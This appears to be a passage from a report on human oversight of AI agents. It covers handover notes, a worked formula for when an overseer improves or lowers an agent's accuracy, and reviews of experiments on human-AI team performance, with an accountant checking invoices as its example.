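> Work paused at 3:10 p.m. A payment of £4,200 will go out at 6 p.m. unless you cancel it. Invoices 1–60 are in the accounts and 61–100 are not. Three emails have gone to suppliers, and one promises payment by Friday. The file report.csv contains individual supplier rows and has not gone to the auditor, who is allowed to receive only totals. Invoices 14 and 37 may be duplicates, but nobody has checked.

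Each statement in the note should link to the relevant file, message or payment. Where possible, ordinary software should fill in the facts from those records. The agent can add its reasons and doubts, labelled as its own account. The note should list what it doesn't cover, such as a system whose records the software couldn't read.

Such a note might also make people overconfident, as the redesigned trace seemed to do in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could test this by giving people half-finished jobs with a note, the full log or both. They would need to record how soon people act, when they can correctly explain the state of the work, and how often they repeat a step, miss a commitment or leave an error uncorrected. To see how much of the difficulty comes from taking over, they could include a comparison group that had done the job from the beginning, like the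 manual drivers in Kuehn and colleagues' study.

Sometimes the accountant should not resume the agent's work. If checking the 60 invoices would take 50 minutes and entering them again only 40, she should restore the earlier version of the accounts and start over. She would still have to deal with the emails, the payment and the promise.

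## Effects on joint performance

An overseer takes time and sometimes introduces errors into correct work, so adding one to an agent doesn't necessarily improve the result. Whether it helps to have an accountant oversee a company's agent, for example, depends on what the company would do without the accountant.

### What to compare the team with

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish "augmentation" from "synergy". Augmentation means that a person and an AI system together do better than the person alone. Synergy, which other researchers call complementarity, means that they do better together than either does alone. The paper discusses an experiment that illustrates the difference. It used the same design for two tasks on which the AI was equally accurate.

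| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people with both tasks, but only the bird-watchers did better with it than either they or the AI did alone. For hotel reviews, the AI would have done better without people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

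Augmentation is the right measure if the law requires a person to make the decision. If the company could let the agent run by itself, comparing the team with the accountant alone is misleading, because a good agent will raise almost anyone's score. Complementarity is a stricter test because it compares the team with the accountant or the agent, whichever scored higher alone. In small experiments it is slightly too strict, since the higher of two measured scores is often partly due to luck.

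### When oversight improves the result

A simple formula shows what complementarity requires of an overseer. Suppose an agent gets a share *a* of its actions right. The overseer detects a share *h* of the wrong ones and successfully repairs a share *r* of those. She also raises a false alarm about a share *f* of the right ones, and a share *w* of these false alarms turns a right result into a wrong one. Then

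joint accuracy = a(1 − fw) + (1 − a)hr.

The first part is the agent's correct work that survives her checking, and the second is the wrong work that she puts right.

Take an agent that is right 95% of the time and an accountant who detects half its errors and repairs 80% of those. She wrongly objects to 5% of its correct actions, and half of these objections do damage:

0.95 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.5) + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.946.

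Out of 1,000 actions by the agent, the overseer corrects 20 that were wrong and spoils about 24 that were right, so the team does slightly worse than the agent would alone. If she would have got 90% right without the agent, the team still does better than she would alone.

For oversight to raise accuracy, the repairs have to outnumber the damage:

(1 − a)hr > afw.

Raising the detection rate from 50% to 60%, or cutting false alarms from 5% to 4%, would be enough here. Knowing the task and the agent's typical failures should help with both. The accountant could also repair more of the errors she finds, which depends on knowing the controls and still being able to do the work. Finally, she could do less damage when she is wrong, for example by asking the agent about a file before discarding it.

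Being more suspicious may not help. The two accountants in the d′ example had the same d′, but one flagged 75% of errors and 10% of correct actions, while the other flagged 50% and 2.5%. With the same rates of repair and damage as before, if the agent is right 95% of the time, the more suspicious accountant lowers the final accuracy to 93.3%, and the more relaxed one raises it to 95.8%. If the agent is right only 80% of the time, the suspicious accountant does slightly better, reaching 88% compared with 87%.

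The formula leaves out the overseer's time and treats all errors as equally serious. It also assumes the rates stay the same when the agent changes, which is doubtful because people tend to check a reliable system less closely.

### More automation and worse recovery

Experiments on older kinds of automation suggest that improving an agent can make its overseer less effective. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They treated a task as having four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or also took over later stages.

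More automation was associated with better results while the system worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse results when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall farther. In the formula, more automation raises *a* but may lower *r*.

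The pattern was stronger in six experiments where some systems only analysed information and others also helped choose the action. The correlations in these experiments were 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for recovery, although the recovery figure seems to come from only two of the six. AI agents go well beyond analysing information, since they both choose actions and carry them out. Onnasch and colleagues advise keeping people involved in choosing actions if recovery matters. For the accountant, that might mean reconciling some invoices herself, since approving a finished file gives her little practice.

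This evidence is fairly thin. Many of the experiments didn't report effect sizes, so the analysis ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. It also counted some human errors as signs of poor awareness, so its results for awareness and performance overlap. Jamieson and Skraaning, who ran the nuclear control-room experiments on transparency, accept that the 18 studies were reasonably chosen but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in complex real-world work.

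### What reviews of human-AI teams found

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – in tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 |
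| – in tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 |
| – when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| – when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the team did worse than the better partner working alone. Compared with that partner, teams did worse on tasks that involved making choices and slightly better on creative tasks. The creative gain wasn't significantly different from zero, but it was significantly different from the loss on choices. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to share, because a person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in the routine parts.

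*Humanwashing* (2026) cites the review to dispute the common claim that putting a person "in the loop" automatically improves performance. But the average loss doesn't mean that oversight usually makes performance worse. Results varied enormously, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received advice from the AI and made the final decision, and few of these people were doing anything like supervising an agent through a long job.

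A newer review by the same researchers covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). The second comparison uses only 54 experiments, because most didn't test the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

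AI agents found the papers for the review, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which is too few to rule out systematic mistakes. The review also includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now outdated.

Giving people a strong AI system doesn't ensure that they will benefit from it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial published in 2024 in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, which wasn't a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

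In the 2026 review, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The earlier review found only three experiments with such a fixed division, too few to show a reliable effect. The newer finding comes from exploratory comparisons between studies that differed in other ways too. Still, dividing the work makes sense for the invoice job, where the accountant could control what leaves the company and the agent could do the arithmetic.

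### Explanations and team accuracy

These averages don't show whether understanding the AI better would improve the result. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by varying what the AI explained. They had noticed that earlier experiments often found that explanations improved team accuracy when the AI alone would have done better than the team. In one of these experiments, on detecting deceptive reviews, people alone were 51% accurate, the AI 87%, and the team 75%.

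Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, to give teams a fair chance of complementarity. More than 1,600 people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation, which was either highlighting of influential words or phrases in a review or a short argument written by one of the researchers for a logic question.

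Teams of people and AI were more accurate than either alone. On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%, while people who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve the teams' accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

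Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people arguments for the AI's top two answers when it was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Doubting an answer isn't enough if the person can't work out the right one. In the formula, such doubt would raise *h* without raising *r*.

A reanalysis in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) makes even the complementarity look less impressive. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people working alone. Almost all the gains came from accepting the AI's answer when it was right. The teams captured only 21–38% of the improvement they could have made by always picking whichever partner was right. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the teams' advantage on the logic questions might not extend beyond the 20 questions in the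 experiment.

These people had the AI's answer but couldn't discuss it. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a language model. Alone, they got 55.5% right. Their accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, and by 16 points with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 39%. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

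Some people were better than others at working with the AI, and this skill was only moderately related to how well they did alone. People whose messages took account of what the AI knew and what it needed to be told tended to be better at working with it, but they had no clear advantage when working alone.

This is some of the best evidence that understanding an AI system helps people get better results from it, but it doesn't prove that understanding caused those results. Language models rated the messages, and a clear message may produce a good answer even if its writer understands little about the AI. The questions were also multiple choice, with no long chain of actions to follow.

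### Novices and experts in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested explanations in the computer game Minecraft, where an agent gathered materials and made some of the parts for a house that a person was building. The person could always see the agent's view of the game. Some versions added a short phrase about what the agent was doing, and others showed the full decision tree it used to choose actions.

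In one experiment, 48 people watched recordings of the game, pausing every two minutes to answer questions. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the agent, and the decision tree also helped them predict what it would do. Neither explanation affected how well they perceived the current situation, presumably because they could already see it.

In another experiment, 30 different people built the house with the agent as fast as they could. Paleja and colleagues call those who were slower at building alone novices and those who were faster experts. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with the decision tree or no explanation. Experts took longer when they had explanations, and also when the display included the agent's guesses about what they were doing as well as its own decisions.

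Better awareness in the first experiment therefore didn't reliably carry over to faster building in the second. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a cooperative agent would do, so reading about it only distracted them. People still rated the agent with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations, so their ratings were a poor guide to which display would save time.

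The experiment had only 13 novices and 17 experts, and the researchers divided them into these groups after seeing how quickly they built alone. It also measured speed with a helpful agent, not whether people caught its mistakes. An expert accountant might likewise lose time reading explanations of routine steps, but the reading could be worthwhile if one explanation exposed a leak.

### Teams with language-model agents

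Studies of language-model agents often test whether a person and an agent together do better than the agent alone. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), 99 people worked with an agent that could message them, wait for replies and edit a shared document. They planned trips, analysed tables of data or wrote the related-work section of a research paper. The researchers then had people compare each result with one that an autonomous agent had produced from the original request.

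| Task | People preferred the team's result |
|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 86% |
| Analysing data | 74% |
| Discussing earlier research | 66% |

The people had preferences and knowledge that weren't in the request, such as how they wanted to organise a topic. The autonomous agent couldn't ask about these, so the comparison partly measures the value of better instructions. The comparison doesn't show how many of the agent's errors people caught. It also doesn't establish complementarity, because nobody did the tasks without an agent.

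In a separate test, a language model played the user and worked with the agent as a team. These teams ran out of steps more often than agents working alone, but the work they finished tended to be better. Which did better overall depends on how unfinished work is scored. For trips planned with GPT-4o, the teams' finished plans averaged 0.67 out of 1 for quality, compared with 0.59 for the agent alone, but teams finished 74% of plans and the agent alone finished 87%. If unfinished plans score zero, the teams' average is 0.49 and the agent's is 0.52. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, teams score higher even when unfinished plans count as zero, at 0.64 compared with 0.57.

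Real users finished every task because they kept pushing the work forward. But communication went wrong in 65% of their sessions, for example when the agent didn't report its progress. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for instance by asking a question the user had already answered. The models date from 2024, and current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three other systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents also did better with a person's help. In an experiment on planning and execution by He and colleagues, however, people who took part in both barely improved on full automation. The simplest explanation for the difference is that people help most when they know something the agent doesn't, and have less to add when a task has a fixed answer and the agent already has the information.

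### What happens as agents improve

A better agent makes fewer errors for the overseer to fix, but it also produces more correct work that she could wrongly change. In the table, only the agent changes, and the accountant is the same as in the worked example.

| Agent alone | With the accountant | Highest false-alarm rate at which she doesn't lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.0% | 20% |
| 95% | 94.6% | 4.2% |
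| 99% | 96.9% | 0.8% |

With the 99% accurate agent, the overseer corrects four wrong actions in every thousand and spoils about 25 correct ones. Riedl and Weidmann found something similar in their data on conversations. With GPT-4o, the more accurate of the two models, most of people's remaining switches from a right answer to a wrong one happened even though the AI's advice was correct.

She may also get worse at the job as her skills fade, and Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to deliberately counteract this. Otherwise, better agents may lower *h* and *r* while also reducing how much either can improve the result.

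One response is to check only the work where the agent is weakest. Suppose the agent is 99% accurate overall but only 80% accurate on jobs that involve documents from outside the company. If the accountant checks only those jobs, she raises their accuracy from 80% to 86%. Knowing where an agent fails therefore becomes more valuable as its failures become rarer.

*Confirmation bias* cites experiments by Liu and colleagues (2021) on three difficult tasks, in which teams of people and AI didn't beat the AI alone. This was true even on cases unlike those the AI had learned from, where people might be expected to remain useful because its training is less relevant. Those systems gave predictions and are now old, so the results are weak evidence about a person who can question a modern agent or look up facts it doesn't have.

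Riedl and Weidmann are more optimistic. They expect stronger models to make skill at working with AI more valuable, because people with this skill gained more on questions the AI tended to get right. Both views could be true, since people may contribute less by correcting an agent's answers and more by telling it what they need.

### What average accuracy leaves out

An overseer can lower average accuracy and still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose the 95% accurate agent handles 1,000 files and gets 50 wrong. One of these errors is a leak that costs £10,000, and the other 49 cost £20 each. The table adds the accountant from the worked example, with each result she spoils also assumed to cost £20.

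| Arrangement | Expected cost of errors |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | £10,980 |
| Accountant repairs 40% of all errors, including leaks | £7,063 |
| Accountant repairs 40% of minor errors but never stops a leak | £11,063 |

Accuracy is about 94.6% in both cases with the accountant, but the costs are very different. Readers can't tell which case a study is measuring if it reports only how many errors people catch. Ordinary experiments may not include any severe errors, so researchers have to plant them or look at records from many organisations.

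Accuracy is also hard to define when the right answer depends on the user. Two travel plans may both meet the original request, but only one suits a traveller who hates early flights. An agent can't be expected to pick that plan without asking. An outside judge who scored both plans as correct would miss how the traveller's choices improved the result.

A team that does slightly worse than the accountant alone may still be worthwhile if it finishes in a tenth of the time. In their 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues put speed, accuracy and creative quality on a common scale, but warn that this doesn't make the gains equally valuable in practice. Their estimates also don't show whether people learn from the work or lose their skills over several years.

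Finally, someone has to answer for the result. A supplier whose data has leaked will want the company to explain what happened and put it right. That may be a good reason to keep a person in charge even if the agent is slightly more accurate alone. But if the accountant signs off on files she has no time to open, the supplier gains very little, and she could be blamed for a leak she had no realistic chance of stopping.
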